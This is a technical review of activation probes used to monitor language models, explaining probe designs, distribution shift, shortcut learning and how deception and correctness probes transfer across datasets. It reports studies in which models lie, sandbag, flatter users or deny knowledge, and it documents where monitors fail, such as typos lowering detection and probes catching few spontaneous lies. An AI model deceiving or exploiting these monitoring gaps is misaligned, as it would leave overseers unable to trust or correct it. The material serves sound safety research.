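# Making probes of language-model activations work on new kinds of data: pruning, synthetic data and shifts written by language models

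## What a probe is and how its transfer to new data is measured

A probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of what the network is processing. For a language model, it might predict whether a request is malicious, whether a statement is true, or whether the model is deceiving its user. Training changes only the probe, while the weights of the language model (the probed model) stay fixed. Probes take little compute to train and run, and they often classify examples similar to their training data almost perfectly. But the data a probe is later used on (the target data) usually differs from the data it was trained on (the source data), and its scores on the target data can be much lower.

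Probes were first used to analyze neural networks. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks to measure how easily such a classifier could tell the image classes apart at each depth. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error rate on photographs fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output.

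Researchers later applied probes to language models. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Azaria and Mitchell with extending probing to truthfulness. In 2023, they trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such classifiers failed on changes as simple as negating a statement.

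Developers now also run probes as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed in its Gemini models. The main attraction of probes is that they need little extra computation, since the monitored model computes its activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its simplest probe uses about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 140 billion for a separate 70-billion-parameter language model reading the same text. A monitor has to work on whatever users type, whereas a probe used for analysis may only need to work on one well-chosen dataset.

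### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector based on the tokens before it, so partway through the layers the vector for "bank" can carry information about whether the text is about money or rivers.

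An activation is the vector for one token after one layer. Its length, d, is the width of the model. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), and the larger Llama-3.3-70B has a width of 8,192. A 200-token prompt therefore produces 200 activations, or about 1.6 million numbers, at each of the larger model's 80 layers.

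Most probes use activations from a single layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training probes on part of the source data and scoring them on the rest.

### From activations to a score

The simplest common design is the mean-pooled linear probe. Write x_j for the activation of the j-th of n tokens. The probe has a weight vector w, also of length d, and a single offset b, and its score for the whole text X is

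$$f(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b$$

Here w · x_j means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and "mean-pooled" means averaged over tokens. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then converts the score into a number p between 0 and 1.

Training consists of finding the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss over the labelled examples, where the label ℓ_i is 1 for a positive example (a malicious prompt, say) and 0 for a negative one:

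$$L = -\sum_i \left[\,\ell_i \log p_i + (1-\ell_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

A positive example with p = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with p = 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes raise the loss much more. For a linear probe the problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. But because the loss covers only the training examples, a weight vector w that sorts them by a cue found only in the source data gets as low a loss as one that sorts them by the intended property.

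Some studies skip the optimisation and use a difference-of-means probe, which sets w to the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative ones. For any choice of w, the score depends only on the component of each activation along w, so it doesn't change if new data moves the activations at right angles to w.

Averaging gives every token the same weight, which is awkward when one harmful sentence sits in a long harmless document. One remedy is the softmax probe, which weights each token by its own score:

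$$f(X) = \sum_j a_j\,(w \cdot x_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot x_j/\varphi}}{\sum_k e^{\,w \cdot x_k/\varphi}}$$

The temperature φ sets how steeply a token's weight rises with its score. When φ is very large, the probe takes nearly a plain average over the tokens, and when φ is very small, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token. McKenzie and colleagues used φ = 5.

An attention probe learns two vectors, a query q that determines how much a token counts and a value v that determines what it counts for:

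$$f(X) = \sum_j a_j\,(v \cdot x_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,q \cdot x_k}}$$

Separating value scores from attention weights can lead to errors. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, those that might lead to significant harm. In one prompt that mentioned a jammer, the value score was high at "jammer", but the largest attention weights fell on "research" and "purposes", and the probe wrongly classed the prompt as low-stakes.

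A multilayer probe, or MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron), first passes each activation through a small neural network. With one hidden layer and mean pooling,

$$f(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j A_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A_2\,x_j)$$

where A_1 and A_2 are learned matrices and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, whereas an MLP probe can bend it, and could for instance flag texts that have either of two features but not both. The extra freedom often buys little. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical questions, and a hidden layer of 128 units gave only a slight gain over a linear probe. Google DeepMind's team has built further variants for very long inputs.

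### What counts as new data

A distribution shift is any systematic difference between source data and target data. The most familiar kind is a change of topic. Mishra and colleagues, for example, trained probes on questions from seven medical specialties and tested them on eight others. They also changed the style by having a language model rewrite questions from textbook prose into abbreviated clinical notes or lower-case internet chat. Length can shift too. Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts and tested on very long ones, partly because training on long prompts raised their costs more than tenfold. The text can also come from a different kind of author. McKenzie and colleagues trained on prompts written by the language model GPT-4o and tested mainly on text by real people, including medical dialogues. In practice these changes occur together. For example, a second medical exam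 differs from the first in its mix of specialties, its phrasing and how its writers devised the wrong answers.

Data is on-policy if the probed model generated it, and off-policy if people or another model did. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) used one dataset of each kind. Its honesty probe read activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the model generated answers under pressure to say something false. Its spam probe read activations from a different model as it processed emails that people had written.

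The distinction between on-policy and off-policy text matters most when a probe is meant to detect the model's own behaviour, because a model reading someone else's lie may not be in the same internal state as a model telling one. But on-policy examples of rare misbehaviour are scarce, so a developer who wants a deception probe may have little besides off-policy text to train it on.

### Rankings and thresholds

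The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC. It doesn't require choosing a classification threshold. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A working monitor needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a case. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases above it. Many studies fix the false-positive rate, typically at 1%, and report the true-positive rate. When harm is rare, even a 1% rate produces many false alarms. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, the monitor flags about 10,000 harmless ones.

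A made-up example shows how the two kinds of measure can give different results. Four texts are harmful and four are harmless, and the developer has set the threshold at 1.5 based on the source data. The target data contains the same sort of texts in a new style, which raises every score by 3.

| | Source data | Target data |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmful texts | 4, 3, 2, 0.5 | 7, 6, 5, 3.5 |
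| Scores of harmless texts | 1, −1, −2, −3 | 4, 2, 1, 0 |
| AUROC | 15/16 ≈ 0.94 | 15/16 ≈ 0.94 |
| Harmful texts above 1.5 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Harmless texts above 1.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

There are sixteen ways to pair a harmful text with a harmless one, and in both columns the harmful text scores higher in fifteen of them, so the AUROC is the same. But with the new style, the monitor goes from no false alarms to flagging half of the harmless texts. If the new style had instead lowered every score by 3, the monitor would have missed all four harmful texts, and the AUROC would still not have changed.

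A uniform shift like this can easily occur with a linear probe. If the new style adds the same vector δ to every activation, every score moves by w · δ. Raising the threshold to 4.5 would undo the effect of the shift in the table, but the developer needs some target data to know that the threshold should be raised. Harmless examples are enough if the aim is only to hold the false-positive rate steady, and they are usually easier to get than harmful ones.

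Mishra and colleagues probed four language models, and for one of them the best threshold on the probe's 0-to-1 output ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of the question.

Moving the threshold does not always help, because a shift can also change how examples rank by score. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added a few ordinary typing errors to each message. The AUROC of a malicious-prompt probe fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, and a new threshold could not fully recover the loss. AUROC averages over all pairs of one malicious and one harmless example, whereas detection at 1% false positives depends on the few harmless examples with the highest scores. McKenzie and colleagues reported a mean AUROC above 0.91 as their headline result, but their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases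 at 1% false positives. That may be tolerable for a probe that only passes suspicious cases to a check that uses more compute, but it would be poor for a probe used as the sole safeguard.

### Testing transfer

Transfer is how well a probe trained on one dataset performs on another. A transfer score is hard to interpret by itself, because an AUROC of 0.75 on new data could mean that the probe transferred badly or that the new data is difficult for any probe. The score is therefore usually compared with a ceiling, which is the score of the same type of probe trained on data from the target dataset. The ceiling depends on how many target examples are available for training, so it isn't a strict upper limit. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes trained on synthetic prompts plus up to 256 samples from the target datasets beat probes trained on those samples alone.

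The most direct test of transfer is to train a probe on one dataset and score it on another. An early large test of this kind was Wagner's 2024 report on the forum LessWrong, *How well do truth probes generalise?* Wagner trained about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, one for each combination of eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and evaluated each probe on every dataset. The datasets ranged from film reviews to statements that one number is larger than another. For each target dataset, Wagner reported every other probe's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of the best probe trained on that target, and this percentage is the "recovered accuracy".

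Among probes on the middle and later layers, 36% recovered more than 80%. The best one, a difference-of-means probe at layer 21, recovered 92.8% on average. Wagner took this as evidence that the model has a single general notion of truth, but cautioned that recovery was not complete.

The measure makes the probes look somewhat better than they are. On a question with two possible answers, a coin flip is right half the time, so against a ceiling near 100% it already "recovers" about half, and a recovery of 80% can still mean one wrong answer in five. With a lower ceiling, the same recovery means even lower accuracy. When a reader asked about the actual accuracies, Wagner replied that the reference values had looked sensible but were not included in the report. The method also compared the answers to one question with each other or, where that was impossible, picked the best threshold for the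 target dataset, so it would not have revealed a failure like the one in the table above.

Developers who have many datasets normally train on all of them, and leave-one-dataset-out testing imitates that. The researcher trains the probe on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. David and colleagues did this with 29 datasets. AUROC dropped from 0.998 on held-out examples from the training datasets to between 0.81 and 0.92 on the left-out datasets, depending on the type of probe. The result depends heavily on which dataset is left out and on whether a similar one remains in the training data.

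Neither of these tests shows which difference between the datasets hurt the probe's performance. To find out, researchers change a single dataset in a controlled way. Mishra and colleagues took 500 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model write every pair in four styles, producing 4,000 texts. Since the medical facts stay the same, a drop in performance between styles suggests that style is the cause. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) applies the same method to deception, using eight styles, including pirate talk and formal academic prose, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples in each. At that size, a 1% false-positive rate rests on two honest examples, so AUROC is a more stable measure. However, the rewriting model may change more than the style, and pirate talk is rather different from the next year's user traffic.

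The choice of test can decide whether a probe looks robust. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model's answer is reliable. They compared the same probes under several designs, keeping the amount of training data constant, and scored them from 0 for chance to 1 for the best achievable result. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 when trained on data that matched the test, 0.46 when trained on a varied pool that excluded the test dataset, and 0.26 when trained on one other dataset for the same task. Reporting only the 0.46 would give a fairly hopeful picture of the probe's robustness. Stacey and colleagues also surveyed earlier work and found no two studies that had tested on the same combination of new datasets.

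## Why a probe learns a cue that fails elsewhere

The truth probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested did badly on negated statements, even after training on the affirmative versions of those statements and on other negated statements. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that such probes learn something that correlates with truth in the training sets but not elsewhere. If so, a successful probe shows only that the activations carry information correlated with the property.

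### A worked example with two cues

An invented example with just two cues shows how this happens. Let y be the label, +1 for a harmful text and −1 for a harmless one. Let s be a shortcut, +1 if the text is informal and −1 if it is formal. Each activation is

$$x = y\,a\,u + s\,b\,v + \text{noise}$$

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a and b set how far the property and the shortcut move the activation. Half of the texts are harmful. The correlation ρ between y and s is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are unrelated.

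The harmful texts have an average activation of a·u + ρ·b·v, and the harmless ones have the negative of this. The difference-of-means probe therefore points along a·u + ρ·b·v, which includes the shortcut whenever ρ is not zero. A text's margin is its score times its label, which is positive if the probe classifies the text correctly. Apart from noise, the margin is a² + ρb² for a text whose shortcut agrees with its label and a² − ρb² for a text whose shortcut contradicts it.

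Suppose a = 1, b = 2, and 950 of 1,000 training texts agree while 50 contradict. Then ρ is 0.9, the agreeing texts have a margin of 4.6, and the contradicting ones have a margin of −2.6. The probe gets every contradicting text wrong, yet its AUROC on the source data is 0.9975, because it misranks only the pairs in which both texts contradict, which are one in 400. The same probe's AUROC is 0.75 on target data where formality is unrelated to harm, and 0 where the shortcut is fully reversed.

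The contradicting texts have a positive margin only if ρ is below a²/b², which is 0.25 here. The developer can lower ρ that far by removing at least 867 agreeing texts or adding at least 521 contradicting ones.

| Change to the training data | Agreeing | Contradicting | ρ | Margin of a contradicting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 0.900 | −2.600 |
| Remove half at random | 475 | 25 | 0.900 | −2.600 |
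| Remove all contradicting texts | 950 | 0 | 1.000 | −3.000 |
| Remove 867 agreeing texts | 83 | 50 | 0.248 | +0.008 |
| Add 521 contradicting texts | 950 | 571 | 0.249 | +0.003 |

Pruning helps this probe only if it changes the balance between agreeing and contradicting texts. A rule that drops every text the probe misclassifies, on the assumption that those texts are probably mislabeled, would delete the 50 texts that could have corrected it. Even well-aimed pruning leaves only 133 texts, while adding data leaves 1,521. Random error in the estimated direction shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so it would be about 3.4 times larger after pruning than after adding data.

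Synthetic data avoids that loss, but the new texts must contradict the shortcut. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut may generate 521 more texts that follow it. If the language model writes only harmful texts, its style becomes a second shortcut.

The amount of correction needed depends heavily on b. With b = 1, the original 950-to-50 split already gives contradicting texts a small positive margin, but with b = 4, ρ would have to fall below 1/16.

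Logistic regression, which minimises the cross-entropy loss, can behave very differently on the same data. A text that the probe already classifies confidently adds almost nothing to the loss, so the fit comes to depend mostly on the 50 contradicting texts. If the noise is small, the direction u alone separates all 1,000 texts, and the direction of a probe trained without a penalty on the weights approaches u even though ρ is still 0.9.

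But this requires some texts that contradict the shortcut. Without them, the labels don't distinguish the property from the shortcut, and if there is also no noise, logistic regression finds the same direction as the difference of means. Regularisation, which penalises large weights to keep a probe from fitting noise, also pushes the probe towards that direction. A strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, where the loss is almost linear and the best direction is close to the difference of means. If the penalty is weak, a probe with several thousand dimensions and only 1,000 texts may fit the 50 exceptions through their individual noise and learn little about harm from them.

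### Which of two cues a probe picks up

Researchers have run this kind of contest on real activations. They took 37 binary features, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and lying or accurate. For pairs of these features, they had a language model write passages with all four combinations. They trained each probe on only two of the combinations, such as Spanish code against English prose. They then tested it on the other two, Spanish prose and English code, to see whether it had learned to separate Spanish from English or code from prose. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, and covered 663 pairs of features.

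The researchers could give each feature a single number, its strength, such that the difference between two strengths predicted how firmly the probe followed one feature over the other. For 96.5% of pairs, strengths fitted on all the other pairs correctly predicted which feature the probe followed. For probes that average over tokens, strength mostly reflected how far the feature moved the average activation. Similarly, in the worked example with ρ = 1, the probe follows the larger feature because the margin is a² − b².

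Language and the replacement of letters with digits throughout a text were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim) were among the weakest. If a developer has no natural examples of a model deliberately underperforming and produces some with an elaborate set of prompts, a probe trained on them may well detect the prompts rather than the underperformance.

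Exaggerating the weaker feature, for example by making every sentence of a passage false, hardly helped. It moved the probe's log-odds by 0.22 on average, while the gaps between features were commonly 5 to 20, and it changed which feature the probe followed in one of the 663 comparisons. Prefacing the passage with an instruction that named the intended feature also had little effect on the probe, though it often worked when the researchers trained the language model itself as the classifier.

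Adding contradicting examples did help, and the researchers found that the number of these examples mattered but their share did not. This differs from the worked example, since only the share matters for a difference-of-means probe. The result is closer to how logistic regression behaves with a moderate penalty. If this result holds more widely, deleting agreeing examples gains little, and a developer would do better to collect contradicting ones.

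These experiments are informal. An AI system carried out much of the work, and the researchers are about 80% confident that their overall explanation is right. The training sets are also harsher than most real data because their confounding is perfect, while real data usually has a few exceptions.

### Cues built out of other cues

In the examples so far, the developer could name the shortcut. The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* raised the more worrying possibility of a shortcut that the developer might not be able to name. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. The post reported that language models seem to represent XORs of unrelated features, including XORs with no obvious use.

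Suppose a developer trains a truth probe on statements that have nothing to do with geography. On that data, "true XOR geographic" is the same as "true" for every statement, but the developer has no imbalance to notice because geography never varies. On geographic statements, the XOR becomes the opposite of "true". If its direction is as strong as the direction for truth, the two contributions cancel (a² − b² = 0) and the probe performs at chance.

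No practical rebalancing of the source data could fully prevent this, because the data would have to be balanced on every other feature the model represents and on XORs that combine three or more features. With 1,000 other features, there are 499,500 XORs of truth with two of them to balance, and longer combinations add vastly more.

The main experiment used statements about where cities are. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". A linear probe on Llama-2-13B could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (their XOR). The same probe on a copy of the model with shuffled weights did no better than the 75% achieved by answering yes whenever either word is present, so having thousands of dimensions does not alone explain the result. However, a commenter ran a similar test on another model, using the name and the sentiment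 of a product review, and got above 90% on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR.

The strong form of the objection also predicts more failure than was observed. If XORs were as strong as ordinary features, almost any change in the data would reduce a probe to chance. But truth probes trained on the "Alice" statements worked fine on the "Bob" statements. Transfer from affirmative to negated statements was worse.

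Rohin Shah, whose earlier claim had prompted the experiments, replied that basic features should be more salient than XORs, in that activations vary more along them. He argued that most XORs are less useful to the model, and that activations should vary little along those that arise by accident. Another commenter suggested that a model computes each feature slightly differently depending on which others are present. That would be enough for a probe to find an XOR, even if the model devoted no capacity to it.

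Later work on a toy network is consistent with this. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained a one-layer network to compute the AND of every pair of its 100 inputs. Every neuron contributed to every output, and different readout weights on the same neurons could produce any other function of two inputs, including XOR. The neuron responses that Newgas lists imply that reading an XOR takes weights at least twice as large as reading a single input, so a regularised probe would tend to favour the single input.

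Faint features can still make a probe fail if enough of them flip. In the worked example, a derived feature with a strength of 0.1 would take only 0.01 off the margin when it flips, while the property contributes 1. A new topic that flipped a hundred such features could cancel the property. Nobody seems to have measured how many flip in a realistic shift, so the objection is more a reason to test on varied data than a proof that probes cannot transfer.

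### One direction or several

In the worked example, the model has one direction for the property, but the source data fails to isolate it. A model might instead have separate directions for, say, stating a false fact and flattering a user. Cleaning up a dataset of false facts would then never produce a probe that detects flattery, and the developer would need examples of both.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both accounts are partly right. They built datasets for five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two unusual kinds of lie. In the sycophantic set, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct changed its answer to a science question to match what a self-described expert believed. In the expectation-inverted set, they prompted the model to play a dishonest person, so the user expected falsehoods and true statements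 counted as lies.

Probes scored an AUROC above 0.95 within each dataset. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth also transferred well between those kinds, but scored only about 0.55 on the two unusual kinds of lie. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below chance, and the labels probably explain much of that. Literal truth goes with the label "lie" in the inverted examples, so a probe that had learned to detect literal truth would have the sign backwards everywhere else, like the reversed shortcut in the worked example.

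A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. This shows that one direction can work for all of these datasets at once. Ying and colleagues go further and take it as proof that a general direction exists and that training on one dataset usually fails to find it. But if two kinds of lie had entirely separate directions p and q, with activations for each kind varying only along its own, the probe p + q would work on both without any shared representation of lying. The test examples also came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the joint probe's score is little evidence of how well it would detect a kind of lie absent from its training data.

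Ying and colleagues also looked for the separate directions. They trained a probe on all datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this to get several perpendicular directions that each worked across datasets. The best classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset. They then removed these directions and trained a new probe on each dataset separately. Each new probe was still accurate on its own dataset but near chance on the others, so the activations held both general and dataset-specific directions.

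Steering experiments gave less support to the general direction. When the researchers pushed the activations of a smaller Llama model along the specific directions, most of them slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, but the general direction slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, which could be good enough for monitoring even if the model itself doesn't use it.

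The relation between these directions also changes with training. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant. A probe that works on sycophantic lies before chat training may therefore not work on them afterwards.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) ran a harder test on the same chat model, checking whether pooled training helps on a kind of lie left out of the pool. The data came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that language models produced themselves, plus one set of instructed lies. Probes trained on one dataset averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on it and 0.732 on the other five. Training on five datasets raised the average on the sixth to 0.850, or 0.915 with the hardest dataset excluded. The pooled probes therefore learned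 something that carries over to some new kinds of lie, but not to all of them.

In the hardest dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, though earlier tests showed that it does know. Al Zami and colleagues tried to detect these lies with persona directions, which require no labelled lies. They had the model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted the average activation for the honest characters from the average for the deceptive ones. After they added characters who deny what they know, the direction scored 0.912 on the dataset.

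Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, and few of the honest answers were, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. To remove that shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. On these, the three main persona directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, no better than the best of many random directions, which scored 0.73.

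They also built a knowledge direction by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. It scored 0.79 on the identical replies. The method also worked on Mistral-Small and, narrowly, on Qwen2.5-72B, but failed on Gemma-3-27B, which had only 34 lies to test on. These results favour the view that lying about one's knowledge has its own direction, which the wording of the replies had hidden. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, and an ordinary supervised probe did about as well on the Llama replies (0.78).

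Pooling can also make a probe worse. When Al Zami and colleagues built the persona direction from ten families of role-play questions, it averaged 0.881 across the benchmark, compared with 0.911 for the best single family. Most of the loss on the hardest dataset came from questions to which an honest character replies "I don't know". This does not really contradict Ying and colleagues, who pooled labelled datasets and used logistic regression with a weak penalty. A difference of means cannot discount a cue introduced by some of the added data, whereas logistic regression can give it little weight if the labels show that it is unreliable.

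### Whether similar directions predict transfer

If transfer depends on how well two probes' directions line up, comparing the directions might show in advance where a probe will fail, but the usual measure, the cosine of the angle between them, works poorly here. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth, although the cosine between it and the probe trained on empirical truth was near zero. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 200, so most of what the plain cosine compares has almost no effect on the probes' scores.

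They replaced it with a version that weights each direction by how much the target data varies along it. For probes w_A and w_B and the covariance matrix Σ of the target activations, it is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Al Zami and colleagues also found that it outperformed the plain cosine on their persona directions, but by a smaller margin (67% compared with 41%).

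The near-perfect fit is less impressive than it looks. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the target data, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between those scores. If w_B comes from the target dataset and classifies it almost perfectly, its scores are nearly a copy of the labels, and the weighted cosine roughly measures how well w_A's scores match the labels. Al Zami and colleagues make the same point. For their single-dataset probes, the plain correlation between scores and labels predicted transfer better, explaining 93% of the variance against 82% for the weighted cosine. Computing the weighted cosine also requires a probe trained on labelled target data, and a developer with that data can measure the AUROC directly.

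## How well probes carry over from one dataset to another

Researchers have tested how well probes that detect wrong answers, deception and faulty code transfer between existing datasets. In most of these tests, performance drops a lot, though the size of the drop depends on the measure, the ceiling used for comparison and what the labels mean.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

The broadest of these tests is ProbeDrift, a framework Stacey and colleagues built to compare test designs. They trained more than 2,000 probes, most on 1,800 examples each, to predict whether answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were reliable. The models answered science, trivia and medical questions and summarised news articles.

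Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), reflects one way a developer might use such a probe. Suppose a system discards answers one at a time, starting with those the probe rates least reliable, and tracks the average correctness of the answers that remain. A good probe makes that average climb quickly. The PRR compares the area under this curve with the area for discarding answers at random and the area for an oracle that always discards the worst answer first:

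$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{probe}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1, a random one has a PRR of 0, and a ranking worse than random has a negative PRR. In an invented example, a probe ranks two right and two wrong answers, from most to least reliable, as right, wrong, right, wrong. As the lowest-ranked answers are discarded, the average correctness with four, three, two and one answers left is 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00, and the mean of these is 0.67. The oracle averages 0.79 and random discarding averages 0.50, so the PRR is 0.167/0.292, or about 0.57. The same ranking has an AUROC of 0.75, so a PRR of 0.57 is a better result than an AUROC of 0.57.

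The probe that did best under shift was a small multilayer network that read middle-layer activations, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Final-layer probes lost more performance. On three question-answering datasets, averaged over both models, the middle-layer probe's PRR was 0.58 when the training data matched the test. It fell to 0.29 with a varied training pool that excluded the test dataset, and only slightly further, to 0.25, when the pool came entirely from a different task.

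The average combines different results for short and long answers. The short-answer probe for Llama kept about three-quarters of its score when the pool excluded the test dataset. On datasets with long answers, the score dropped from 0.32 to 0.03.

Task similarity was a poor guide to how well probes carried over. For short answers, training on one other question-answering dataset gave a PRR of 0.26 for Llama and 0.11 for Gemma, while the same amount of data from several datasets for a different task gave 0.35 and 0.30. Variety probably helped, but it can't fully explain the gap, because a single dataset from a different task also did better, at 0.32 and 0.21.

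Probes also compete with methods that need no training. The simplest is the probability that the model itself assigns to its answer, which scored 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma on short answers. The only probe-based method that beat it on shifted short-answer data was a hybrid that also used this probability. Stacey and colleagues then built their own hybrid, which relies more on the answer's probability the further an example lies from the training data. Under the three larger shifts, it scored exactly the same as the probability alone, so it protects the developer from a failing probe without making the probe itself work on new data.

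Linear probes still performed well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on each dataset separately, so the failures don't mean that the activations lack the information. The activations seem to relate to correctness differently in different datasets.

### Deception probes on other kinds of deception

A 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research prompted much of the interest in deception probes. They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as it followed instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested them in more realistic scenarios. In one, the model traded on inside information and hid this without being told to deceive. The study reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

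A later experiment reused the large model's replies but ran them through five smaller Llama and Gemma models (1 to 9 billion parameters). The three datasets covered role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Depending on the model, probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on. They averaged 0.468 across the 30 transfers to a different dataset.

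The worst transfers were from role-play to sandbagging, where the probes had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models. They usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones, like the reversed shortcut in the worked example. Flipping the sign would raise the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the sign was wrong. The other 25 transfers averaged only about 0.52, so the reversals explain only part of the poor transfer.

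As with any test between existing datasets, the scores don't show which difference caused the failures. The role-play examples are free-form dialogues, while the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers, and the model's reason to deceive also differs. Even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99 within the sandbagging set, which suggests that the set contains an easy cue that has little to do with deception.

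The experiment also doesn't refute the 2025 result, because the small models were reading lies that a much larger model had told, and they may represent deception less clearly. But using a larger model doesn't solve the problem by itself. The truth probes of Ying and colleagues came close to chance on two unusual kinds of lie in a 70-billion-parameter model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also describes role-play failures in a test of eight earlier truth and deception probes.

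False alarms can make a probe expensive to use even when it still detects most lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that check replies before a developer uses them to train a model. Flagged replies go to a more expensive and more reliable labeller. The main dataset, DolusChat, has 65,000 examples in which a system prompt contains sensitive facts and the reply either discloses or conceals them.

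Hollinsworth and colleagues first trained a probe on DolusChat. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the lies, the false-positive rate stayed below 3% for every model with more than 1 billion parameters. They then trained the probe on MASK, a set of 1,000 examples in which the prompt pressures the model to lie, and tested it on DolusChat. At the same detection rate, the false-positive rate for Qwen models rose above 30%. The probe transferred better for Llama models, but for the 8-billion-parameter one it still flagged about half of the truthful replies when the threshold was low enough to catch 99% of the lies.

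A probe trained on DolusChat's stock replies, which are off-policy (not written by the probed model), also gave many false alarms on replies that the model wrote itself. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful replies at high detection rates.

### Lies with and without an instruction

Most training data for deception probes consists of lies that a model was instructed to tell, because these are easy to produce in bulk. A monitor, however, has to catch lies that nobody asked for. Hollinsworth and colleagues generated on-policy replies to the DolusChat prompts and recorded whether each prompt included an instruction to deceive, which let them compare the two kinds of lie.

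The detector's AUROC across all lies was 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. But at the threshold used, it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

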